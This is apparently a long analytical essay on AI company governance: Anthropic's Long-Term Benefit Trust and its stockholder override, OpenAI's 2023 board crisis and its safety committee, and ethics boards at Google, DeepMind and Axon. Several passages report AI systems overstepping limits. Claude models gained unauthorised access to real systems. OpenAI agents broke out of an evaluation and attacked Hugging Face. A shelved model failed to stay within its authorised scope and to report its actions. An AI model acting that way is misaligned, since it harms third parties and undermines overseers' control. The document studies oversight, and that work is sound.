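A charity could have made the first commitment, but it would have struggled to raise billions of dollars. An ordinary company could have raised the money but would have faced constant pressure from its investors. The Trust was a compromise in which investors receive the profits, while trustees who receive none choose most of the directors. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and said it wasn't yet ready to recommend it to others.

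*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, made the main criticism of the Trust. It objected that Anthropic cited the Trust as a reason to believe the company would put safety before profit, but kept the details private. Stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust on terms that outsiders couldn't see. Anthropic hadn't publicly shown that the trustees could do anything the stockholders disliked.

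The post qualified its claim with "maybe". An 85% threshold and many divided investors would make the Trust quite secure, but a low threshold, or a few allied investors holding most of the votes, would leave it with hardly any power. Outsiders couldn't rely on the Trust without knowing which was the case, and a company that wants credit for a safeguard should disclose how it can be removed.

The prospectus partly answers this criticism. In it, Anthropic tells investors that the Trust elects a majority of the board, and the company could be held liable for misleading them. Investors had the chance to read this before buying more than $90 billion of shares, so they can't complain of surprise if the trustees choose a director who cares a great deal about safety. Anthropic also warned them that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at their expense, according to NDTV Profit.

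But the prospectus also revealed how much power the founders had acquired. Legal 500's newsletter says that control lay with the Trust in the first draft, but that in the final version "the trust picks the board, and the founders carry the vote." The founders took most of those general votes from other stockholders, since the Trust had never had them. The Trust lost more from the reported arrangement that lets founders and employees overrule it. A large part of an independent board's job is to restrain the chief executive, and Amodei, who holds that post, is one of the seven founders.

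The newsletter praises the drafting. Anthropic created the founder share before selling any stock to the public, so it avoided the legal trouble that Cloudflare's founders face in a Delaware court for trying to add such control seven years after their company listed. This timing makes the position of Anthropic's founders hard for investors to attack. It also suggests that anyone who wanted a stronger Trust should have insisted on one before November 2026.

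Corporate lawyers still treat the structure as unproven. *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), a podcast interview with the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, presents it as an experiment in corporate governance, much as Morley and his colleagues did three years earlier. After OpenAI's crisis in 2023, Tallarita argued that even inventive governance would struggle to contain the profit motive.

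He has a point, because investors can apply pressure without votes. Anthropic has promised its cloud suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars over the next decade, much of which it must pay even if it doesn't use the computers. Zinner reports that Google has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more in financing on request, subject to conditions. Trustees who wanted a six-month pause would have to find directors willing to explain to lenders and suppliers how the company would keep paying them.

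### The case for an override

Anthropic defends the failsafe by arguing that trustees can be wrong. Five people who choose their own successors could become foolish or corrupt, or fall under the influence of a government. Even well-meaning trustees could elect incompetent directors. Nobody had run a company this way before, and Anthropic thought it rare to get something like this right on the first try. Without any override, a mistake in the trust agreement could leave one of the world's most powerful companies under the control of people nobody could remove.

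This is a strong argument for having some remedy, but the agreement already contains remedies besides the stockholder override. Trustees serve short terms and their colleagues can decline to re-elect them, although this won't help if all of them have gone wrong. The company and its long-standing stockholders can also go to court if the trustees stop serving the Trust's purpose. A judge would require evidence that the trustees had done so, whereas stockholders can vote to override them because they dislike losing money.

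A supermajority is a good test when voters' interests differ. If 85% of people with conflicting interests agree that a trustee is incompetent, they are probably right. But Anthropic's stockholders share an important interest in the company's valuation. A safety delay that cut a $1.5 trillion valuation by 20% would cost them $300 billion, and each would lose in proportion to their stake. They might reach 85% quite easily in the situation for which Anthropic created the Trust.

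Raising the threshold to 95% would help less than it seems, because the votes would still come from people with the same reason to object. Anthropic could instead restrict what the override does. It might let stockholders replace the trustees after six months' notice and a published explanation, but not reverse a decision the trustees had already influenced. Stockholders could still remove bad trustees, but the override would do little for people who wanted to release a model next week.

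The founders and employees have more varied motives than outside investors, and some would accept a large loss to prevent a catastrophe. But many of them also believe, as outsiders may not, that the world is safer with Anthropic at the front of the AI race, so they could vote to overrule a costly delay without feeling that they had chosen money over safety. If 90% of them voted that way, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the trustees had made a bad mistake or had been the only people in the company willing to stop.

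## What the Long-Term Benefit Trust has done so far

Since 2023 the trustees have chosen four directors, replaced most of their own members, and privately advised Anthropic's leaders. They don't appear to have done anything that would prompt someone to override them, and nobody appears to have done so.

### Filling the board seats

Anthropic promised in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in 2023, that the trustees would elect a majority of the board within four years. Under an earlier version of the Trust, described in investment documents from 2021, the Trust was to choose its first director in 2023.

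The trustees made their first appointment to Anthropic's board in May 2024, choosing Jay Kreps, who ran the data software company Confluent. Six months earlier, OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman, and worried investors and clients had asked Anthropic whether the same thing could happen there. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them all that it couldn't. With respect to the Trust, this was easy to say, because the trustees hadn't yet appointed anyone to the board.

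The Trust appointed Reed Hastings to Anthropic's board in May 2025. Chris Liddell joined on 13 February 2026, but Anthropic (2026) didn't say that the Trust had chosen him. When Vas Narasimhan joined in April, Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board.

The trustees therefore met the four-year deadline with about a year to spare. They look slower counting from when they could first have acted. According to one 2024 press report, the Trust's right to fill three of five seats began that November, which would mean the trustees took about 17 months to use it. Defenders reply that the schedule set the earliest dates for appointments, not deadlines, and that a few months is a reasonable time to find the right person.

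That is a good defence of any single appointment, since a bad director can do harm for years. But until the trustees had appointed a majority of the board, the other directors could outvote or at least block their appointees. In February 2026, when the Trust's appointees held three of the six filled seats, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause.

The board had also grown to seven seats, which allowed both Dario and Daniela Amodei to stay. On a five-seat board with three Trust directors and one chosen by investors, ordinary stockholders would have had only one seat, so one of the Amodeis would have had to leave. On the larger board, Trust directors still outnumbered the others by only one.

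It lasted at most two months. Kreps resigned in May, presumably over a conflict of interest, according to loops, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. Anthropic disclosed its July security incidents and planned most of its stock market listing while the board was evenly split and the chief executive could break ties. Nobody has publicly explained why the trustees left the seat empty for so long.

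Some critics also object to the directors the Trust chose. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a hostile post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that at least one of them has shown no concern about human extinction. None of the four is an AI safety researcher. But Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has experience holding back a valuable product until safety tests are finished. According to The Standard, he and Liddell are the current members of the board's safety and risk committee.

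### The trustees who came and went

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left, with the stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research institute | 2023 | December 2023, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024, to join the US AI Safety Institute |
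| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 | January 2026, end of term |
| Zach Robinson | Head of Effective Ventures US, later of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 | January 2026, end of term |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | August 2026, to become an Anthropic executive |
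| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | Still serving |

The Trust is supposed to have five members, but it has not had that many since Matheny left in December 2023. For 14 months after Christiano's departure, it had three members. When Stubbs joined, Kahn reported that one seat was still vacant.

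The Trust's expertise has broadly moved from AI safety towards national security, law and economics, although it never had much expertise in AI safety. Of the first five trustees, only Christiano was a researcher in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Matheny had worked on AI and national security, and the other three ran charities.

Nobody with Christiano's background has replaced him. In 2023, Anthropic's list of the trustees' fields began with AI safety. When Bernanke joined, the company said the trustees' combined experience covered global health, national security, law, policy and economics. But the amended prospectus still lists AI safety among the fields trustees are meant to cover, according to Financial Express.

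Cuéllar came closest to a career in AI safety. He had co-led a working group on advanced AI for California, and its report informed SB 53, the state's law on companies that build advanced AI. Stubbs has written about how to reproduce AI-assisted research when a model can answer the same question differently each time. That experience is useful for judging test results, but it isn't a career in AI safety.

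The new trustees may be better suited than a researcher to parts of the job. They mainly choose directors, and Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve through the 2008 crisis, has more practice than most alignment researchers at making unpopular decisions during a market panic. Mowshowitz describes the Trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

But trustees also have to recognise when something has gone wrong. If Fontaine and Bernanke asked for the results of Dana's pathogen test, they would see whether the model had passed, but they might not know to ask how hard the testers had tried to get dangerous answers out of it. Some critics have suggested that the Trust employ its own safety expert, who would own no equity and whom Anthropic couldn't fire. This would probably help more than adding another eminent trustee.

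### From trustee to executive

Fontaine's appointment fits the stated aim of bringing in national security experience. Anthropic justified it by citing the growing overlap between AI and geopolitics. Cuéllar's departure is harder to reconcile with the Trust's purpose.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January that Mariano-Florentino Cuellar had become a trustee. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*, he left on 4 August to lead the company's work with governments, reporting to Daniela Amodei. He had spent just over six months helping to choose the directors who supervise her and her brother.

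He probably didn't become a trustee to get the job, since in January he was planning to move to Stanford that summer and run two academic programmes there. Anthropic also made clear that he had stepped down from the Trust before joining the company. He may well give the company's leaders more cautious advice than another candidate would have.

Neither announcement gives the date when Cuéllar and Anthropic began discussing the job or indicates whether he stayed out of the Trust's decisions after that. A US official in his position would have had to stay out of decisions affecting the prospective employer. If the Trust has a similar rule, it hasn't published it. Without one, a trustee who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to go along with what the company wants.

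Trustees can also grow close to the company without leaving the Trust. Bernanke, for instance, is to contribute to its economic research.

### Four difficult decisions in 2026

The February rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case in which the trustees should have been involved. The policy required the board, which Liddell had joined 11 days before the rewrite, to consult the trustees before changing it. If Anthropic followed that rule, the three trustees at the time, Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar, had a chance to object. The company's announcements about the Trust since then don't mention what they advised.

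When Robinson left in January, he wrote that he was impressed by how well the commitment to safety and public benefit had endured as Anthropic grew. This is the closest any trustee has come to commenting on the company dropping its best-known safety commitment, but he wrote it a month before that happened and may not have known it was coming.

Dario Amodei signed the public statements in the Pentagon dispute. Fontaine had spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon, so he presumably had a view, but his part in the decision isn't public. Anthropic lost business by refusing the contract terms on principle. Trustees who thought the mission required the refusal had no reason to intervene, so their silence is much less surprising here than over the policy rewrite.

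On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It later said it was analysing the incidents and planned to work on an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The trustees could have demanded the internal records under their agreement with the company, and the directors they had appointed could have asked for a delay to the next release, but neither is known to have happened. Cuéllar joined management five days after the disclosure, leaving three trustees, including Bernanke, who had served for less than a month.

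The share structure for the listing affected the Trust. The directors would normally have had to approve the new founder share before it went to stockholders. Both Amodeis stood to gain from it, so a careful board would have left the decision to the other directors, most of whom the Trust had appointed. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan therefore probably approved it. This is an inference from how boards usually work, and the press accounts of the prospectus in The Standard and The Straits Times don't include their votes.

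The trustees' role depends on whether the listing weakened their powers. If the founders and employees gained a new right to overrule them, under the amendment rules Morley and colleagues described, either the trustees agreed to the change or a supermajority of stockholders imposed it. If the founders already had a similar right under the older charter, the trustees may have had nothing to approve.

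### Reading silence

This public record does not show that the trustees do nothing, since they might have left much the same record by doing their job well in private.

The trustees may have agreed with the company about the policy. Karnofsky thought that a lone pause might achieve little, and three sensible trustees could have reached the same view. They may also have objected privately and won something in return. The new policy has provisions for external review, and outsiders can't tell whether a trustee insisted on them. Or the trustees may have disliked the change but not opposed it, because they lacked the nerve or knew that their three directors couldn't win a vote.

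Silence from the trustees is only weak evidence that they accepted the rewrite. Suppose an outsider thinks they were equally likely to have opposed or accepted it, and that trustees who oppose something say so publicly one time in five. Hearing nothing should then lower the outsider's estimate that they opposed it from 50% to about 44%. If the Trust's rules required trustees to publish any objection within 30 days, and they complied nine times in ten, silence would lower the estimate to about 9%. These figures are invented, but a duty to publish objections would clearly make silence much more informative.

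The trustees' public remarks are no better as evidence. Most appear in the company's own announcements, where people joining or leaving are nearly always polite. Fontaine called the Trust a valuable mechanism to "help Anthropic's leadership navigate critical decisions", and Shah said its role is to appoint directors who will balance stockholders' interests with the mission. Neither mentioned stopping the company from doing something, but trustees would be unlikely to bring that up in a welcome notice. A trustee may have been more critical in a talk or an interview that few people noticed.

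Some public acts would be much more revealing.

| Act | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The trustees remove a director and give a safety reason | They are willing to use their main power |
| A trustee or director publishes a dissent | At least one of them disagreed and didn't get their way |
| The Trust's directors block a release or transaction that management wants | They can win a vote that costs the company money |
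| The trustees appoint a director whom the chief executive opposed | Having to consult him doesn't give him a veto |
| Stockholders, or founders and employees, overrule the trustees | The trustees resisted but lacked the power to prevail |

None of these is known to have happened. Kreps's departure doesn't count, because he resigned and nobody has suggested that the trustees forced him out.

The listing will make some of these acts harder to hide. US securities rules give a listed company four business days to report that a director has left. If the company knows that the director resigned over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, it must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director wrote about it. Anthropic was private when Kreps resigned, so it had no such duty. If Hastings resigned over a skipped safety test after the listing, investors would probably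 learn why within a week. But the rule doesn't cover trustees, so if Shah resigned over a disagreement, Anthropic could still announce the departure without mentioning it.

### Whether the listing was a pressure test

The Trust is untested under pressure. Its trustees have appointed directors, so they have some power, but they are not known to have insisted on anything that management or investors badly wanted them to drop. The policy rewrite might have been such a test. The pledge to pause was given up, but this doesn't show that the trustees yielded, because nobody outside knows whether they thought the pledge worth defending.

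The case for counting the listing is stronger. Anthropic rewrote its share structure when more money was at stake than ever before, and the founders gained control as a result. The trustees still kept the right to elect four of seven directors, and Wall Street did not insist on removing it.

But keeping the Trust's majority doesn't seem to have hurt the listing much. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company priced its shares above the planned range of $70 to $78 and sold 980 million of them instead of 825 million. No powerful investor or founder is known to have asked for the Trust's majority to be removed, so the listing did not test whether that right would survive such pressure.

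The trustees' protection from being overruled may deserve a harsher judgment. If the founders and employees could not overrule the trustees before the listing but can now, that protection failed when the founders wanted more control, even if the trustees agreed to the change. Comparing the old and new trust agreements would show whether this happened.

The next test may come from a promise Amodei made on the day of the listing. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". If he ever wants to release a model before the evaluators are satisfied, the Trust's directors can cite that promise in opposing him.

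They may also be able to show that the company can afford to wait. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its listing brought in more, and $69.8 billion of its commitments to suppliers fall due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal. Its commitments total about $895.4 billion, so it couldn't stop earning for long. But these figures would make it hard for a chief executive to persuade a director that a three-month delay would ruin the company.

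## Safety boards at OpenAI, Google and Axon

Anthropic's trustees have to work through the company's board because they can't give managers orders, so it matters what a board can do. Some boards can dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. OpenAI now also has a committee that can delay the release of a model. The ethics panels at Google and at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, could only give advice.

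In Dana's case, a board with the power of dismissal could have replaced the chief executive who shipped her company's model without the pathogen test. A committee with the power to delay releases could have left him in his job and held the model back until she had run the test. An advisory panel could have told him to run the test, but he could have ignored its advice as he ignored Dana's.

### Altman's dismissal and return

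OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. Donations couldn't pay for the computers it needed, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary and capped what investors could earn from it. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and owed their duty to the mission. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board. In its documents, OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

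The board had six members that November. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at the company. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. OpenAI said its independent directors held no equity. Any four directors could dismiss the chief executive without the investors' consent.

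On Friday 17 November the three outside directors and Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

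Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the directors to take Altman back. On Sunday night the directors instead hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, to replace Murati. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft. On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed the letter threatening to follow them. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. By late Tuesday the directors had agreed to Altman's return.

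The staff's threat to resign was believable because they had been told that Microsoft would hire them all, whereas most people can't afford to quit in protest. The letter containing that threat gave Microsoft's offer most of its value, because a lab with only Altman and Brockman would have taken years to catch up. The directors also couldn't use shares to put pressure on Altman, because he held no equity in OpenAI.

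The staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier that year. Altman's departure put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

It isn't possible to tell how many people signed because of the sale, since loyalty to Altman, fear that the company would collapse, or the sight of hundreds of colleagues' names could also have led them to sign.

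### Overpowered or badly prepared

Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance couldn't reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, which they blamed for their own defeat. There is good reason to agree. The directors had the authority to make their decision, and it was reversed without a court ruling. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to much of its technology, so it could have rebuilt most of the company if the staff had joined it. Nadella said during the crisis, "We are below them, above them, around them."

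A less flattering account is that the directors handled Altman's firing badly. They gave the staff no reason to doubt a popular chief executive, did nothing to win over Microsoft, and appointed an interim successor who was soon working to bring Altman back. Testimony from 2026 makes their silence look like a worse mistake, because they had reasons to give. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Sutskever told the court in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year. Murati testified that Altman had "undermined" her and didn't always tell the truth. Sutskever and Murati were the directors' two best witnesses in November 2023, but both had signed the letter against the directors by the Monday after the firing.

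The four directors acted in secret because, Toner later said, they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. Secrecy got them through the vote, but it also kept them from winning over 700 employees and a major investor beforehand, so they had no allies afterward.

Better preparation would probably have kept some of the staff on the board's side, and might have given it weeks instead of days. It seems less likely to have changed the result, because the share sale would still have been pending and Microsoft would still have been hiring. Either way, the one time OpenAI's directors used their power to dismiss the chief executive, the dismissal was reversed.

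The old board won some concessions. Altman and Brockman initially lost their board seats, D'Angelo kept his, and Altman accepted an investigation. The law firm WilmerHale reported its findings to the new board in March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. Altman rejoined the board that month.

The same summary said that a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, led to the dismissal. If so, the episode doesn't show how the staff would respond to a board that held back a dangerous model. In depositions played at the trial, however, the former directors said they had raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes, and Toner called the original mission "deeply related" to safety, according to Courthouse News. A board will also struggle to oversee safety if it can't rely on what the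 chief executive tells it.

### The committee that can delay a release

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, about two weeks after Leike resigned. The committee was weak at first. Altman was one of its four members, along with D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and the board's chair, Bret Taylor, and its job was to make recommendations to the full board.

After a 90-day review, OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent oversight committee with the authority to delay launches, Peters reported for *The Verge* that September. Altman and Taylor left the committee. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, served alongside D'Angelo and Seligman.

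At that point OpenAI's board could still have abolished the committee at any time. That became harder in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' returns. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the restructuring back to Altman's dismissal and return. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so either state could have sued to block the plan. Both agreed not to object, on conditions that OpenAI accepted.

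The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the most detailed published terms for OpenAI. Under those terms, OpenAI's nonprofit keeps a special class of stock that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors.

| What OpenAI agreed to | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore stockholders' financial interests | OpenAI hasn't published what it counts as a safety or security matter |
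| The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions | The right rests on a contract that isn't public |
| The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | The nonprofit's board can change the committee's authority, though it must notify the attorney general first |
| The committee's chair doesn't sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings and see its safety information | Managers may not tell the board everything |
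| Within a year, a second director will serve only on the nonprofit's board | The other directors can still serve on both |
| The company supplies the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles disagreements | Somebody on that board has to ask |

Delaware's terms are similar. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that the state's attorney general will get advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. A San Francisco court handles disputes under the California agreement, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent. The directors of 2023 had no such outside authority behind them. But a later attorney general could consent to end the agreement, and one with other priorities might not enforce it.

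Observers disagreed about how much control the nonprofit had kept in the deal. The Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett told LAist that it envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped organise opposition to the restructuring, saw two "silver linings" in the rule about considering only the mission and the committee's power to halt deployments, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit.

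Weissman's remark is a little unfair to the directors who dismissed Altman, but nearly all of them have left. Of the ten members of the nonprofit's board in early September 2026, only Altman and D'Angelo had been directors before the crisis. Nine of the ten also sat on the company's board. If the committee blocked a release that the company's directors wanted, almost the same people could vote, as the nonprofit's board, to narrow the committee's authority. Altman has a vote on that board. Research on company boards also suggests that directors appointed under a sitting chief executive monitor him less closely.

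Several directors also do business with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners who had opposed the restructuring, says six of the ten directors have commercial ties to the company or its market. Taylor runs a firm that builds chatbots using OpenAI's models. D'Angelo, a founding member of the committee, runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. A customer who wants the next model soon has a reason to dislike delays, even if he owns no OpenAI shares.

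The nonprofit has its own financial interest. Its stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, so a safety delay that cut the share price by 20% would cost it about $40 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases. Under the rule that they consider only the mission, directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests. But a director could tell himself that funding cures is the mission, much as Luis might if he had pledged his shares to charity.

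### What the committee did in 2026

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said it had "sort of formally requested" delays to models twice, and had caused others by asking for more information before its final review. This is more than anyone has shown for Anthropic's trustees. But he didn't identify the models or give dates in the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, so both requests may have come before 2026. He also said that nobody had pushed back, so the delays don't show whether the committee would hold firm against opposition.

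The July attack on Hugging Face would have been a good time for the committee to intervene. According to Not For Private Gain, staff connected suspicious activity by OpenAI's agents to a cyber evaluation on 27 June, and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, and the agents then broke out and spent a weekend attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible.

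The public doesn't know what role the committee played in those decisions, or whether anyone told its members about the earlier incidents. The power to halt a release wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI was still testing the models. The California agreement also covers how the company develops models, so the committee could arguably have demanded changes to the tests, but only if it had known about them.

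Kolter and his colleagues are part-time directors. Lopatto and Field, covering the trial for *The Verge*, reported that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. All of them work for the company, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to helping the nonprofit oversee it. When a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff doing safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. His answer may fairly describe who does the research, but it is worrying because the nonprofit is supposed to be able to overrule the company.

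After the attack, OpenAI (2026) said that the committee was overseeing its review of the incident. The company then made several costly decisions about its models and publicly presented those decisions as its own.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. The company was also holding back its largest planned training run. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the large run had restarted on 28 August and that the new model's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and gave its reasons in its *Safety overview* (2026). None of these documents mentions the committee.

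OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because, according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* likewise attributes the decision to the company and doesn't mention the committee. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* again described the pauses and the shelving as the company pacing itself.

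The public record doesn't show that OpenAI's safety committee, rather than management, decided on any of the 2026 pauses or the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee may have insisted on some of them in private. If its approval right works as California intended, it presumably had to accept the release of GPT-6 Astra and could have set conditions. But OpenAI named the committee when describing the review of the July attack, so the committee's absence from the other accounts is mild evidence that managers took the lead.

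It matters who decided, because managers who can pause training can also restart it. OpenAI restarted its largest training run ten days after saying it was on hold. The new safeguards may well have justified this, and OpenAI was clearly willing to devote substantial computing power to them. It estimated that monitoring alone used about 20% as much as the activity being monitored. Outsiders still can't tell whether anyone independent agreed that the safeguards were sufficient.

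The Preparedness Framework gave the committee an obvious chance to show its independence. OpenAI had said it would update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, the grade that Saunders had argued about with a senior executive. In September 2026 it put Astra at that level for cyber capabilities without having made the update. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising safeguards when it needed them. The committee could have refused to approve the release until OpenAI had updated the framework, but there is no sign that it asked for the update.

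Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and was among the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust, announced on 9 September that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. If he stays off the company's board, he can be the second director whom the attorneys general required to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

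He joined six days after the release of GPT-6 Astra and nearly three weeks before OpenAI shelved that model's successor. He may have contributed to that decision, though neither he nor the company is known to have said so. Christiano asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard the committee is untested, because although it has delayed models, nobody is known to have tried to stop it from doing so.

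### DeepMind inside Google

Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, had asked for an ethics and safety board as part of the deal. Google never said who was on the board. According to *Supremacy* (2024), a history of the AI race by the journalist Parmy Olson, the board met at the headquarters of Elon Musk's company SpaceX in 2015 and then faded away. Musk attended the meeting and helped found OpenAI later that year.

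DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating with Google for a stronger safeguard, a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that a panel made up mostly of Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

The founders had sold DeepMind before settling how it would be governed, so they were asking its owner to give up control and get nothing in return. They also needed the owner's money. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 alone, and that year Google's parent company, Alphabet, waived £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Hassabis could have threatened to leave, but he would have left behind the computers, the research and most of the staff. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put him in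 charge of both.

DeepMind did create an outside panel for its health business. In late 2015 the company had begun receiving the records of about 1.6 million patients from the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, to test Streams, an app that warned doctors of kidney injury. The arrangement caused an outcry when it became public in 2016, and in July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the trust had broken the law. DeepMind had meanwhile appointed nine independent reviewers to the panel, with the former MP Julian Huppert as chair. They could question staff, commission audits and publish their findings, but they had no power to stop any of the company's work.

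Their second annual report, in June 2018, raised concerns about DeepMind Health's relationship with Alphabet. That November, Google announced it was taking over Streams, and DeepMind disbanded the panel. The company said the panel had been designed for a British business and probably wouldn't suit a global one. The takeover ended the reviewers' jobs, although they had the right to publish criticism of it. Google later withdrew Streams.

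### Google's ethics council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as face recognition. Its members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi; the former diplomat William Burns; Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation; and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company.

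One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James, citing her statements about transgender people and immigrants. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google dissolved the council and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions. The council had never met, and Google isn't known to have replaced it.

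Staff pressure brought down both this council and OpenAI's directors, but the petitioners at Google objected to who was on the council rather than defending a product or a chief executive from interference. Some of them wanted more restraint on Google. The company could have replaced James and carried on, but that would probably have started a row with conservatives, and keeping her meant a row with its own staff. Closing the council did Google little harm because the council had no important powers.

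Google still had its AI principles, in which it promised not to build AI for weapons. It had published them in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Google removed the promise in February 2025, and no outside board had the power to object.

### Axon's armed drones

Axon's ethics board had a better record than Google's council, at least for a while. Axon founded it in 2018 with outside experts in policing, law and technology. In June 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, because the technology was unreliable and worked worse on some groups of people. Axon agreed not to sell the feature for the time being, even though police forces might have bought it.

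In the spring of 2022 the board voted eight to four against letting a few police forces try drones carrying Tasers. On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones that schools could install to stop such attacks. The plan went far beyond the trial the board had rejected, and Smith hadn't taken it through the board's usual process.

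The members published their objections the same day. Smith paused the project on 5 June, but nine of the twelve members resigned the next day anyway. They said they had lost faith in Axon's willingness to use them as it had promised.

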